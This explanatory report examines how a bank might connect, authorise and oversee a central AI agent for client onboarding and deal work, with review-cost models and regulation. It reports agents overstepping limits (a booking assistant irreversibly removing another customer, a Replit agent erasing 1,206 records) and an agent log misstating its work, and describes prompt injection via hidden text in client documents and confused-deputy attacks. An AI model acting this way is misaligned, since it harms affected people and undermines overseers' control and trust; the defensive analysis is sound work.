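Goldman's agents read onboarding documents, while the bank's compliance system keeps the official record of each client. An agent that followed a file from the first request for documents to the open account would need access to more systems, six of them at the invented bank.

| System | What the agent reads | What the agent changes |
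|---|---|---|
| Client records | Names, contacts, earlier dealings with the bank | Adds owners, directors and a risk rating |
| Document store | Registration papers, accounts, contracts | Files new documents |
| Company registers | Official lists of directors and owners | Nothing |
| Sanctions screening | Possible matches | Submits names and, if allowed, closes matches |
| Email | The client's replies | Sends requests and reminders |
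| Core banking (accounts and balances) | Whether the client already has an account | Opens the account |

An analyst with an assistant makes these connections herself. She saves the registration papers from an email, asks the assistant who the owners are, and types their names into the screening program. The assistant can read what she gives it or, if the bank has linked it to her mailbox and files, what she is allowed to open. The bank doesn't have to link email to the screening program or decide again who may see what, but it has to do both if a central agent moves the information instead.

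### Four ways to connect

A programming interface, or API, lets one program send another a structured request, such as for the directors of a particular company, and get a structured answer. It is usually the most dependable connection, but engineers have to build and maintain a link to each system, and a link can break when the supplier renames a field. An old core banking system may have no interface for opening an account. Security is often poor because developers in a hurry give the agent a permanent API key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US government's standards institute, warns that such a key works for anyone who gets hold of it and gives broad access to whatever the interface offers.

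The number of separate links grows quickly. If a bank uses four AI products and each needs all six systems, it has 24 links to maintain. With a common standard, each product and each system needs only one connector, or ten in total. The best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by Anthropic in 2024. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a consistent way for AI systems to discover and use outside tools and data. MCP standardises how an agent requests a list of a company's owners, but not what "owner" means. A register might list only people who hold more than a quarter of the shares, while the bank's own records list every shareholder.

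Every connector is also another program with permission to enter the firm's systems. Salesloft's Drift, for example, is a sales chatbot that connects to other companies' customer records. Attackers breached it using access tokens, the credentials that let one program into another. Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, writes that the tokens had stayed active for months after the work they served had ended, and that the breach compromised more than 700 organisations.

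An agent can also operate the screen as a person does, by looking at an image of it, clicking and typing. This works with almost any system and needs no help from the supplier, but it is slow, and the agent may type in the wrong box if a form is redesigned. Suppose the bank connected all six systems this way and the agent handled each one correctly 97% of the time. If failures were independent, it would handle all six correctly on only 83% of files (0.97⁶). South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues point out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that such agents bypass the permission controls built into APIs. The application still enforces the limits of the account the agent logged in with, but those limits were set for a person doing a whole job.

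The last option is to copy data from all the systems into one store, so the agent can compare the client's papers with the bank's records in a single search. But copies go out of date. If the bank copies its sanctions data every night, a director added to the sanctions list at nine in the morning won't appear in the copy until the next day. The copy also has to keep the original permissions. If only lawyers can open a certain contract in the document store, somebody has to copy that rule to the new store and update it when people change jobs. The agent can only read from the copy, so it still needs another way to open the account.

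A bank would probably combine these methods, with live links for sanctions screening and copies for old correspondence.

### When a supplier limits access

Much of a firm's data is in software it rents, and the supplier decides what outside programs can do with that data. Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed its terms in May 2025 to forbid bulk export through its API. It also limited new commercial apps from outside its marketplace to one request a minute for reading conversations, and each request can return at most 15 messages. At that rate, a program needs about 11 hours to read a channel with 10,000 messages. Glean, whose product searches a firm's data across many programs, told customers it could no longer keep a long-term index of their Slack messages.

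Salesforce sells its own agents, so the restriction helps it against competitors. But suppliers also have a security reason for such limits, because the Drift attackers reached customers' data through this kind of outside connection.

Slack kept the higher limits for software that a customer builds for its own use. Rules like this favour a large bank with its own engineers over a small investment firm that buys a finished agent from a vendor. Either firm would need to check each system's contract to see whether an outside agent may read the data, how fast and at what price, and whether it may keep a copy. An agent that operates the system through its screen might get around a technical limit, but it could still breach the contract.

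### Whose rights the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as an employee, and NIST has found that this is already common. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026), a security firm's blog post, says that if a web page tricks such an agent into exporting a customer list at two in the morning, the log shows an employee making a permitted export.

A central agent also can't complete onboarding with one employee's borrowed rights, because nobody at the bank may carry out all eight steps. The analyst can propose a risk rating but can't accept the file, and the compliance officer can accept the file but can't open the account. Banks divide these powers so that one dishonest person can't both bring in a client and approve them. An agent with the analyst's rights would have to stop at the compliance review, and giving it three people's rights would combine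 powers that the bank doesn't let any one person hold.

The agent can instead have its own account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, recommends giving every agent a distinct identity with its own keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and denying access to any agent not on it. Actions are then logged as the agent's, but the log may not record who the agent was acting for.

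A separate account also creates a new weakness, because people can use a powerful agent to do things they are not allowed to do themselves. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. The guidance gives an invented example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a firm's finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because a trusted agent made every change.

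Delegation avoids much of this by recording both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. Darinor points to a technical standard, stable since January 2020, that puts both identities in one token. The bank can then allow an action only if the person and the agent both have permission for it. For example, the onboarding agent can close a watchlist match when it works for the financial-crime specialist, but not when it works for the analyst, who isn't allowed to close one herself. When the agent closes a match, the log records both the agent and the specialist.

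This is harder when no person started the work. If a client's email arrives at night and the agent replies with a request for a missing certificate, nobody has delegated that task. The bank could record a standing authority from the head of onboarding that allows the agent to request documents but nothing else. South and colleagues note that the same agent may switch between acting alone and acting for a user, so its token has to show which it is doing. Agents also pass work to other agents, and according to Darinor, nobody yet enforces the full chain of delegation.

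### What the agent may read, change and undo

*Least privilege* is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its work requires. Booth and colleagues ask how a firm can apply it to an agent whose actions are hard to predict. In onboarding, the steps follow a known order, so the firm can tie the agent's rights to each step. It can let the agent submit names while a file is being screened, and open an account only after a compliance officer has accepted that file. The system has to check these rights at every action, because the agencies' guidance warns that attackers can exploit permissions checked only at start-up.

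Letting an agent change data calls for more care than letting it read data, and some changes are much easier to undo than others. Staff can remove a document that the agent filed under the wrong client, but they can't recall an email, and opening an account for a sanctioned owner may break the law within minutes. It therefore makes sense to base the agent's permissions on how easily staff can reverse each action, even within one system.

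In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user wanted a place in a class but had never approved this way of getting one. Kolhe mentions a more damaging case, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit erased 1,206 customer records in seconds.

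The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out onboarding and deal review, since even reading a client's file exposes sensitive data. The guidance also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval, which suggests that the agencies expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work anyway. A bank that does so can use these controls but can't cite the guidance as support for its decision.

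### When a client's document contains instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Someone can exploit this by hiding a command in a document, an attack called *prompt injection*. For example, an importer's annual report might contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to treat the ownership check as complete.

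Onboarding is especially exposed to hidden commands because the people the bank is investigating supply the documents. Filters catch some of these commands, but in their guidance the agencies expect input controls to reduce such risks only partly, so the bank also has to limit what a misled agent could do. For example, one agent could read the client's papers and only fill in a form with fixed fields for names, dates and shareholdings. A second agent, which never sees the papers, would act on the form. A false name could still get through, but the hidden commands would be much less likely to make the second agent email the file to a stranger.

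The same trick can work on an analyst's assistant. If the assistant can only show her text, the worst result is a wrong answer, which she may not notice. Once it can send email from her account, it needs much the same protection as the central agent.

### Keeping one deal's secrets from another

The investment firm has a harder problem with permissions. Suppose one team is negotiating to buy a food company while another considers a loan to its main competitor. Each team holds confidential information that the other must not use. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act requires registered advisers to have written policies against misusing important non-public information. Firms comply partly through *information barriers*, which restrict who can open a deal's files and who may discuss it.

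An assistant that can open only its user's files stays on that user's side of an information barrier. A central agent that works on every deal has information from both sides, and it can leak that information without showing anyone a forbidden document. If it retains information from earlier work, a warning from one deal may appear in its advice on another. Even a refusal to discuss a company can reveal that the firm has a deal with that company.

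Averages can also reveal confidential information. Suppose an employee asks the agent what the firm has been paying for food companies. On Monday, the agent answers that the average across four deals is 8.0 times annual profit. On Friday, after a fifth deal, it says the average is 8.4. The employee can then work out the confidential price of the fifth deal, which must be 5 × 8.4 − 4 × 8.0 = 10 times profit. Booth and colleagues raise this kind of problem as an open question when they ask how to decide whether a user may see what an agent has combined from several sources.

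Telling the agent to keep secrets is weak protection, because it may misjudge what is secret or follow a hidden command. It is safer to keep the information from it entirely. The firm can run a separate copy of the agent for each deal, with its own identity, documents and memory, and shut it down when the deal ends. Each copy would still serve the lawyers, analysts and finance staff on its deal, so the system would remain central in the sense used here.

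With this separation, the agent can't learn from one deal to the next, so the firm loses one of the attractions of a shared system. A person could review what each copy has learned and release the general lessons, such as checking whether a factory's lease passes to the buyer. That review takes expert time and may not be worthwhile for a firm that does six deals a year.

### When records conflict and nobody wrote down the rule

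Even with perfect access, the agent may not know how to handle what it finds. Suppose the register lists three directors for the importer. The client's letter lists two, because one resigned last month, and the bank's own records include a fourth from a 2019 loan. Always trusting the register could give the wrong answer, because registers can be weeks out of date. An experienced analyst would ask for the resignation letter, but if no manual describes that step, the agent may not know to take it.

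*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, calls this difference *work openness*. In closed work, somebody has specified the relevant information, interfaces and rules before the agent starts. In open work, the agent has to discover and interpret them as it goes. Onboarding is closed work for most files, but agents like Goldman's get the exceptions, where written rules are most likely to be missing.

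The agent could study old files to learn how people made decisions. Suppose one compliance officer accepts proof of address up to six months old, while another sets the limit at three months. In the old files, four-month-old documents pass about half the time, and nothing explains why. More files wouldn't help, because the officers have to agree on a rule. Other rules are unwritten, and the people who know them may not want to share them, like the law-firm employee who kept his prompts to himself.

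Some evidence, most of it indirect, suggests that missing information limits what firms get from AI. The September 2025 report in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, covered businesses that use the model through its API. Across types of task, 1% more input went with about 0.38% more output, so a task with twice as much input had an output about 30% longer (2^0.38 = 1.30). The report suggested that firms may have to modernise their data and gather scattered knowledge before they can use AI for complex work. That is a reasonable reading, but output length is a poor measure of quality, and a long report needs more source material whether a person or an AI writes it.

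*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) covers Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022. The researchers measured how closely each technical field was tied to AI by counting how often its patents also carried AI-related classifications. Companies with stronger AI capabilities gained more in productivity and innovation if they worked in fields with closer ties. The researchers argue that fragmented or incompatible data raises the cost of using AI in the other fields. Their measure describes whole fields rather than individual companies' records, and the data predate today's agents. The study therefore supports the general idea that usable data helps companies benefit from AI better than it supports any claim about how much a bank would gain from organizing its records.

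The gap in Codex use between OpenAI's staff and its customers fits too, since access to files and systems probably explains part of it.

### Official work on agent identity

Standards for agent identity are still developing. Booth and colleagues wrote their February 2026 paper to plan a NIST demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside organisations. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference talk. The conference programme still described the project as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which enabled the Drift breach. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) moved from common mistakes to design principles.

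NIST says firms can already issue short-lived tokens that work for one narrow purpose in one system. A firm's older software is often the obstacle. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents need detailed answers about permissions from systems that are still maturing. A client database that only distinguishes "may edit" from "may not edit" can't let an agent change an address without also letting it change a risk rating.

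The planned project also leaves out agents from untrusted outside parties. If the importer uses its own agent to answer the bank's requests for documents, the bank will have to decide for itself how far to trust that agent.

### Which of these needs an assistant shares

The programme entry for *How AI Reshapes Organizations* (QCon AI, 2026), a December 2026 conference talk, lists what firms need as they move from individual AI use to shared workflows: connections to data and tools, permissions, handoffs to people, and ways to test the results. The speaker works in sales and marketing at OpenAI. The list is sensible, but much of it also applies to individual tools. Booth and colleagues, for example, expect even an agent that helps staff with calendars and policy documents to need managed access to several data sources.

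| Need | Assistant | Central agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current, accurate data | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from hostile text | Yes, if it reads outside documents | Yes |
| Written rules for exceptions | Useful, but the user can fill the gaps | Yes |
| Permission to change several systems | Rarely, as the user can make the changes | Yes |
| Powers that no single employee holds | No | Yes, to finish a whole case |
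| Barriers between cases | Mostly those that already bind the user | The firm has to build them |

The last two needs come from centralisation. The others depend more on how much the AI can do without its user, which is changing as assistants are connected to email, files and other programs.

Centralisation can make control easier. If 200 analysts each build a private agent that runs under their own login, the bank has to track what 200 agents can access, perhaps without a list of them. NIST warns that agents on employees' own computers are hard to manage centrally and tend to leave passwords and keys in local files. One onboarding agent with its own account could do more damage than any one of those 200, but the bank would know it exists and could switch it off.

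## How people direct, check and take over from central agents

Switching an agent off is the crudest way to control it. While it runs, the bank's staff also have to see what it is doing, approve some of its actions and correct its mistakes.

An analyst can do all this with her own assistant in a chat window. She knows which client she is asking about, and the exchange ends when she has her answer. A client's file stays open much longer. Xu and colleagues call such work *persistent* because it continues after the agent delivers its part. Other people still have to approve or contribute, and later events can reopen it. Suppose a much larger bank than the one in the earlier examples takes on 400 business clients a day and each file stays open for 30 working days, so that 12,000 files are open at any moment. Nobody could know which of them to ask about. If the agent asked for what it needed in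 a chat message, the message would reach whoever had started that conversation, who may be on holiday or not allowed to decide.

### What replaces the chat window

The basic replacement is a *case queue*, a shared list that shows where each file is, how long it has waited and who has to act next. The bank can also use it to set priorities, which agents judge poorly. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites an engineer whose agents made trivial requests as urgently as serious ones. The bank can put a possible sanctions match ahead of a missing middle name, however urgently the agent words its request.

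Some actions need *approval* before the agent takes them. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft that operates a web browser, asks its user before it does anything irreversible. The user can also edit its plan before it starts (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). In onboarding, a compliance officer would approve opening an account, but nobody would need to approve filing a document. For a client owned through trusts in three countries, the analyst might first edit the plan to specify which registers the agent should search. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that asks about everything can let more bad actions through than one that asks less, because each request tires the reviewer and makes the next approval more automatic.

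*Escalation* means that an agent passes a case to a person because it isn't allowed or able to decide the case itself. Unlike approval, which depends on the action, escalation depends on the case. If the agent can't tell whether two relatives control a company together, it should send the analyst that question with the relevant documents, not just a file marked "unclear".

Reviewers also need a *view of the evidence*. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) argues that a slightly worse answer with its evidence attached may be more useful to a firm than a better one that nobody can audit. The evidence should come from the underlying systems rather than the agent's account of its work. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in Magentic-UI's log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. For onboarding,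 each owner's name could link to the line in the company register it came from. The view should also list what the agent looked for but couldn't find, such as records in a foreign register that was offline.

A correction in a chat usually helps only the person who makes it. In a central system, a bank's compliance officer who rejects a four-month-old proof of address can turn her decision into a rule for later files and get a list of earlier files that broke it. A mistaken rule entered on Monday morning could affect 2,000 files by Friday evening, so the bank would want to test each new rule on old files and have a second person approve it before it takes effect.

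Finally, staff need to be able to *stop* the agent or *take over* from it. They should be able to stop one kind of action while the agent's other work continues. If the sanctions data fail to load, for example, the agent can go on collecting documents but must not open accounts. An analyst who takes over a file has to see what the agent has already sent to the client, or she may ask for a certificate the agent has already requested. Staff can't realistically take over every file, because at 20 staff hours each, the 400 files that arrive in one day would take 1,000 people a full day to process by hand. If the agent stops completely, most clients will have to wait, so the bank should decide in advance which clients' files are too urgent to wait.

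### How many hours review takes

Suppose the agent escalates 15% of the 400 files each day and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each escalation. That takes 400 × 0.15 × 20 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 staff hours a day. Checking every file for five minutes instead would take about 33 hours. Three people who each work eight hours can handle the escalations, but they have no spare capacity if the rate rises to 18%. In the queueing model described earlier, overloaded reviewers let more files through unread.

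Which rule is better depends on how many errors each one catches and what a missed error costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same checking formula as the queueing model, written here in minutes:

chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−V/t)

V is the number of minutes spent checking, and t is the average time it takes to find an error. If t is five minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a 20-minute one finds 98%.

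Suppose the agent gets 2% of files wrong, or eight a day. The table compares three rules: review only the escalated files, check every file for five minutes, or do both, spending 20 minutes on each escalated file and five on each of the others. Doing both takes 48 staff hours a day. A missed error is counted as the extra staff time needed to correct it later.

| Share of errors that fall in escalated files | Caught by escalation alone | Caught by checking every file | Cheapest rule |
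|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (no better than chance) | 1.2 a day | 5.1 a day | Escalation alone if a missed error costs under 3.4 hours, every file up to 36 hours, both above that |
| 50% | 3.9 a day | 5.1 a day | Escalation alone under 11 hours, both above that |
| 80% | 6.3 a day | 5.1 a day | Escalation alone under 28 hours, both above that |

Checking every file equally makes sense only if the agent is bad at flagging its own errors. Once half its errors fall in the files it escalates, the bank does better either to review only those files or to pay for both kinds of review. A misspelled street name might take an hour to correct later, but an account opened for the wrong owner could take weeks to investigate, in addition to any fine. The bank can therefore have staff review only the addresses the agent escalates, but check the ownership data in every file.

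The fixed times of five and 20 minutes are also wasteful. Lijo derives the best checking time for a draft that is wrong with probability q:

V = t × ln(q/q†), where q† = t/(c − R)

Here c is the time lost to a missed error, in minutes, R is the time to repair one found at review, and q† is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. With t at five minutes, R at ten and c at 600, q† is 0.85%. In the middle row of the table, 6.7% of the escalated files contain an error, compared with 1.2% of the others. The formula gives ten minutes to each escalated file and 1.6 to each of the others. This takes slightly less than the 20 hours required for escalation alone, and the bank misses 3.4 errors a day instead of 4.1. In practice, opening a file may take longer than 1.6 minutes, and an exception needs a decision as well as a check.

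### When agents produce more than people can read

Review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to the company's study of its own workforce. Wilmers and colleagues report that in August 2026, agents that employees had started themselves worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to one in the research organisation. Marketing employees would have needed 12 hours to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the figure as 26 hours for legal and policy staff, 43 for finance staff, and 424 for engineers and researchers, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

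Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. An idle agent costs a firm very little, though, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A bank should care how long its clients wait, and an agent can be idle for hours without delaying a file that is waiting for a certificate anyway.

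Employees responded by managing their agents, for example by having one agent sort other agents' requests. The share of sessions spent on such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, although that estimate comes from an automatic classifier reading one-line summaries of 2,000 sessions. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of this increase came from the company's growth, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody.

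Few firms resemble Anthropic. It makes the model its employees use, it tripled in size within a year, and one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Outsiders can't check the underlying data. The study also counts sessions that individual employees started, so it mostly describes the burden of many private agents. A central queue could lighten that burden by sending each question once, to the person who can answer it. It could also add to the burden on a few people, such as the compliance officers, who would receive everybody's questions.

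### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

Experiments suggest that reviewers often find only a small share of errors and don't realise it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

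People who found the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. More skilled programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants caught 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly. That would be a problem for a bank whose agent is right 98% of the time, because its staff would rarely see a failure.

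If a five-minute check finds 39% of errors instead of 63%, t in Lijo's formula is ten minutes. In the middle row of the table, checking every file would then catch 3.1 errors a day, fewer than the 3.5 that escalation alone catches, and would still take 13 more hours. The programming tasks may be harder or easier than onboarding files, so a bank would have to measure its own detection rate, for instance by planting known errors.

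Experts miss errors too. In an experiment described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, some deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A reader can therefore do worse with a bad suggestion than with none. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, and they caught large errors more often than small ones.

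Reviewers often judge work by signs that have little to do with whether it is right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as evidence of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that an agent had followed its plan. Effort matters as well. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. If the compliance officer can approve a file with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the bank is discouraging corrections.

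A better display can speed up checking without making it much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant screenshot. Twelve people used it to judge whether an agent's answers were right. They took 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old display, but their overall accuracy was about the same (77% with the new display and 73% with the old). They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of seven compared with 3.6. The green tick beside each requirement may have reassured them, even where the agent had ticked it wrongly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real gain in accuracy.

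Too much trust in an agent also makes a reviewer look productive. In one case in Lijo's model, an agent is wrong in more than 8.5% of drafts, but the reviewer believes it errs only a tenth as often. She appears to save 12 minutes per draft, but the firm loses 33.5 minutes overall because the extra errors take up more time later.

### Work that moves to the reader

Colleagues who receive AI-written material also have to check it, often without knowing that an AI wrote it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of American desk workers had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. Recipients estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. Averaged over all desk workers, that is about 18 minutes a week, or a third of the 53 minutes that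 the average worker saves with generative AI according to the adoption tracker discussed earlier. The ratio is rough because both figures are workers' own estimates from different surveys. But the 53 minutes are reported by people who use AI, who may not know how much time their colleagues spend on the results.

Even good AI-written material takes effort to read. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people had 15 minutes to prepare a professional case. AI improved their preparation, but those who received a complete AI analysis at the start reported the most effort, probably because they had to read it as well as the case file. Participants who could choose which questions the AI pursued found the work less demanding. This suggests giving the compliance officer a short conclusion, with evidence she can open as needed, rather than a ten-page risk assessment.

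### Who answers for an approved decision

Because an agent can't pay a fine or lose a licence, the regulator will hold the bank responsible, and inside the bank, the compliance officer answers for a file she approved. Liu makes the same point about law firms, where lawyers remain accountable for advice even if agents reviewed the contracts. But under the escalation rule, nobody looks at 340 of the 400 files. The manager who decided those files could go through should answer for them, so the bank ought to record who set the rule and when.

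It is also unfair to blame an officer for an error she had no real chance to find. If the bank gives her five minutes and only the agent's summary, it has made her responsible without giving her control. A log of the documents she opened would show whether she was careless or the bank gave her too little to work with.

Some laws require a person's decision whether or not AI is involved. In the European Union, a senior manager has to approve a business relationship with a politically exposed person, such as a minister, so the agent can prepare that file but can't accept it. Other laws deal with automation directly:

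- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows them by contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. It protects a sole trader but not a company.
- The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks use AI in these checks but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept or refuse a client.
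- The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee, override and stop systems it classes as high-risk, and that they are made aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Once those rules apply, they will cover AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary onboarding of companies.

A signature alone may not satisfy such rules. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. By the same reasoning, an officer's approval might not count as meaningful intervention if the officer accepts whatever the agent proposes. The anti-money-laundering regulation also seems to bar European banks from reviewing only the cases an agent escalates, since it covers every acceptance and not just the doubtful ones. It is still unclear how closely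 officers must review each file.

### Will better agents make review unnecessary?

In a study of 86 deployed agent systems cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. That reliance could fall if agents keep improving quickly and software does much of the checking. The table uses Lijo's formula for the best checking time to show how much difference better agents could make, assuming 400 files a day that are all equally likely to be wrong.

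| Agent's error rate | Review a day if a missed error costs 10 hours | Review a day if it costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 hours | 106 hours |
| 1% | 5.5 hours | 83 hours |
| 0.5% | None | 60 hours |
| 0.1% | None | 6 hours |

The reply is right for cheap errors. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% removes four-fifths of the review, and halving it again removes the rest. For expensive errors, the first halving removes only about a fifth of the review. The bank misses the same number of expensive errors at every error rate in the table, about one every three days, because reviewers respond to a better agent by spending less time checking rather than by catching more errors. This last result holds exactly only for the formula used here for finding errors, and roughly for others.

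The bank also has to know the error rate before it can stop checking. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.85%, it has to check 352 files and find no errors. For the more expensive kind of error, it has to check about 3,600. A large bank that handles 400 files a day needs one day for the first test and nine for the second, but an investment firm that reviews six deals a year has too few to run either. Even an agent with half the permitted error rate would pass less than a quarter of the time. The bank has to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

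Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If a bank processes 400 files a day and each review takes 20 minutes, the first system requires about 52 hours of review a day and the second about 39. A bank choosing between agents should therefore compare how well each one identifies its doubtful cases, as well as its accuracy.

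Automatic checks can remove many errors before a person sees the file. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. A checker that found 71% of the onboarding agent's errors would cut the agent's error rate from 2% to about 0.6%. By the formula, the cheaper errors would then need no human check, and the expensive ones would need 65 hours of review instead of 106. The real saving is probably smaller, since the remaining errors are hard to find. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

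All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. In onboarding, the most dangerous error is often an omission too, such as an owner missing from the file. Software can catch it by comparing the file with an outside register, if the register is complete. Automatic reviewers can also check too little when they are told that errors are rare. Lijo told one that the AI whose drafts it was checking made a tenth as many errors as it did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none.

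Anthropic's code offers some support for reading less of what agents produce. Its engineers could not have read everything their agents wrote, yet that code was deleted or reversed no more often than code the same people wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the software. But engineers may have kept the hardest work for themselves, and software has tests that fail visibly when something breaks. No such test catches a missing owner in a bank's client file, so the bank may first learn of the mistake from an investigator.

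## What reorganising costs, and when individual tools are the better choice

A firm has to pay for connections, permissions and reviewers before a central agent system saves it anything. Supporters of redesign reply that earlier technologies also paid off only after firms had reorganised around them, and their main example is the electric motor.

### What factories gained from electricity

The economist Paul David compared computers with electricity in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that he did so to try to explain why computers had spread without raising measured productivity. American factories began to adopt electricity in the 1880s, but total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919. It grew by more than 5% a year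 between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Over the same ten years, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

At first, many factory owners used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts and belts that had carried power from the steam engine. Once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange machines in the order the work required and stop one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983) concludes in *From Shafts to Wires* that the extra output from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

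David and Wright say much of the delay occurred because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. They also attribute part of the growth of the 1920s to changes in how firms hired and used workers, after mass immigration ended and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices in a decade. New floor plans therefore explain only part of the jump from 1% to 5%.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studies individual cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that switched to electricity raised their total factor productivity by about 9% relative to mills that did not. In a separate comparison, fully electric mills were about 11% more productive than mills without electricity. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water were only 3% more productive than mills without electricity, and that difference could be due to chance.

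We would expect this pattern if adding motors to an old factory achieves little. But the second comparison is between different mills, and those that went fully electric may have had better managers or newer buildings. Damron also has no record of floor plans, so he infers that mills reorganised from the fact that the extra machinery and power explain little of the gain. He does not observe what the conversion cost either, so some of the owners who kept their steam engines may have been right to do so.

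### Computers and the J-curve

The evidence on computers is closer to the present question. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, used data on individual firms and found that computers, workplace reorganisation and new products were *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when combined with the others. For example, computers and reorganisation would be complements if they raised a firm's output by 2% and 1% separately but by 6% together. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, similarly conclude that organisational investments strongly influence what computers are worth to a firm.

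These studies have the same weakness as the McKinsey survey, since well-run firms may be better at both using computers and reorganising. They also report averages, which can hide expensive failures. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, cites a study of American hospitals that introduced electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers cut their costs, but only after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, and had seen little benefit.

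Economists call spending on training, data, software and reorganisation *complementary investment* when a new technology yields little without it. Accountants mostly record it as an ordinary running cost, which distorts productivity figures. Suppose a bank has 100 employees who together open 100 accounts a day. It assigns ten of them to redesign the process for a year, and the other 90 open 90 accounts a day. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because measured output excludes the new process the ten are building. The next year, all 100 employees use the new process and open 105 accounts a day. Measured productivity rises by 17%, but most of the rise comes from the ten employees returning to their normal work.

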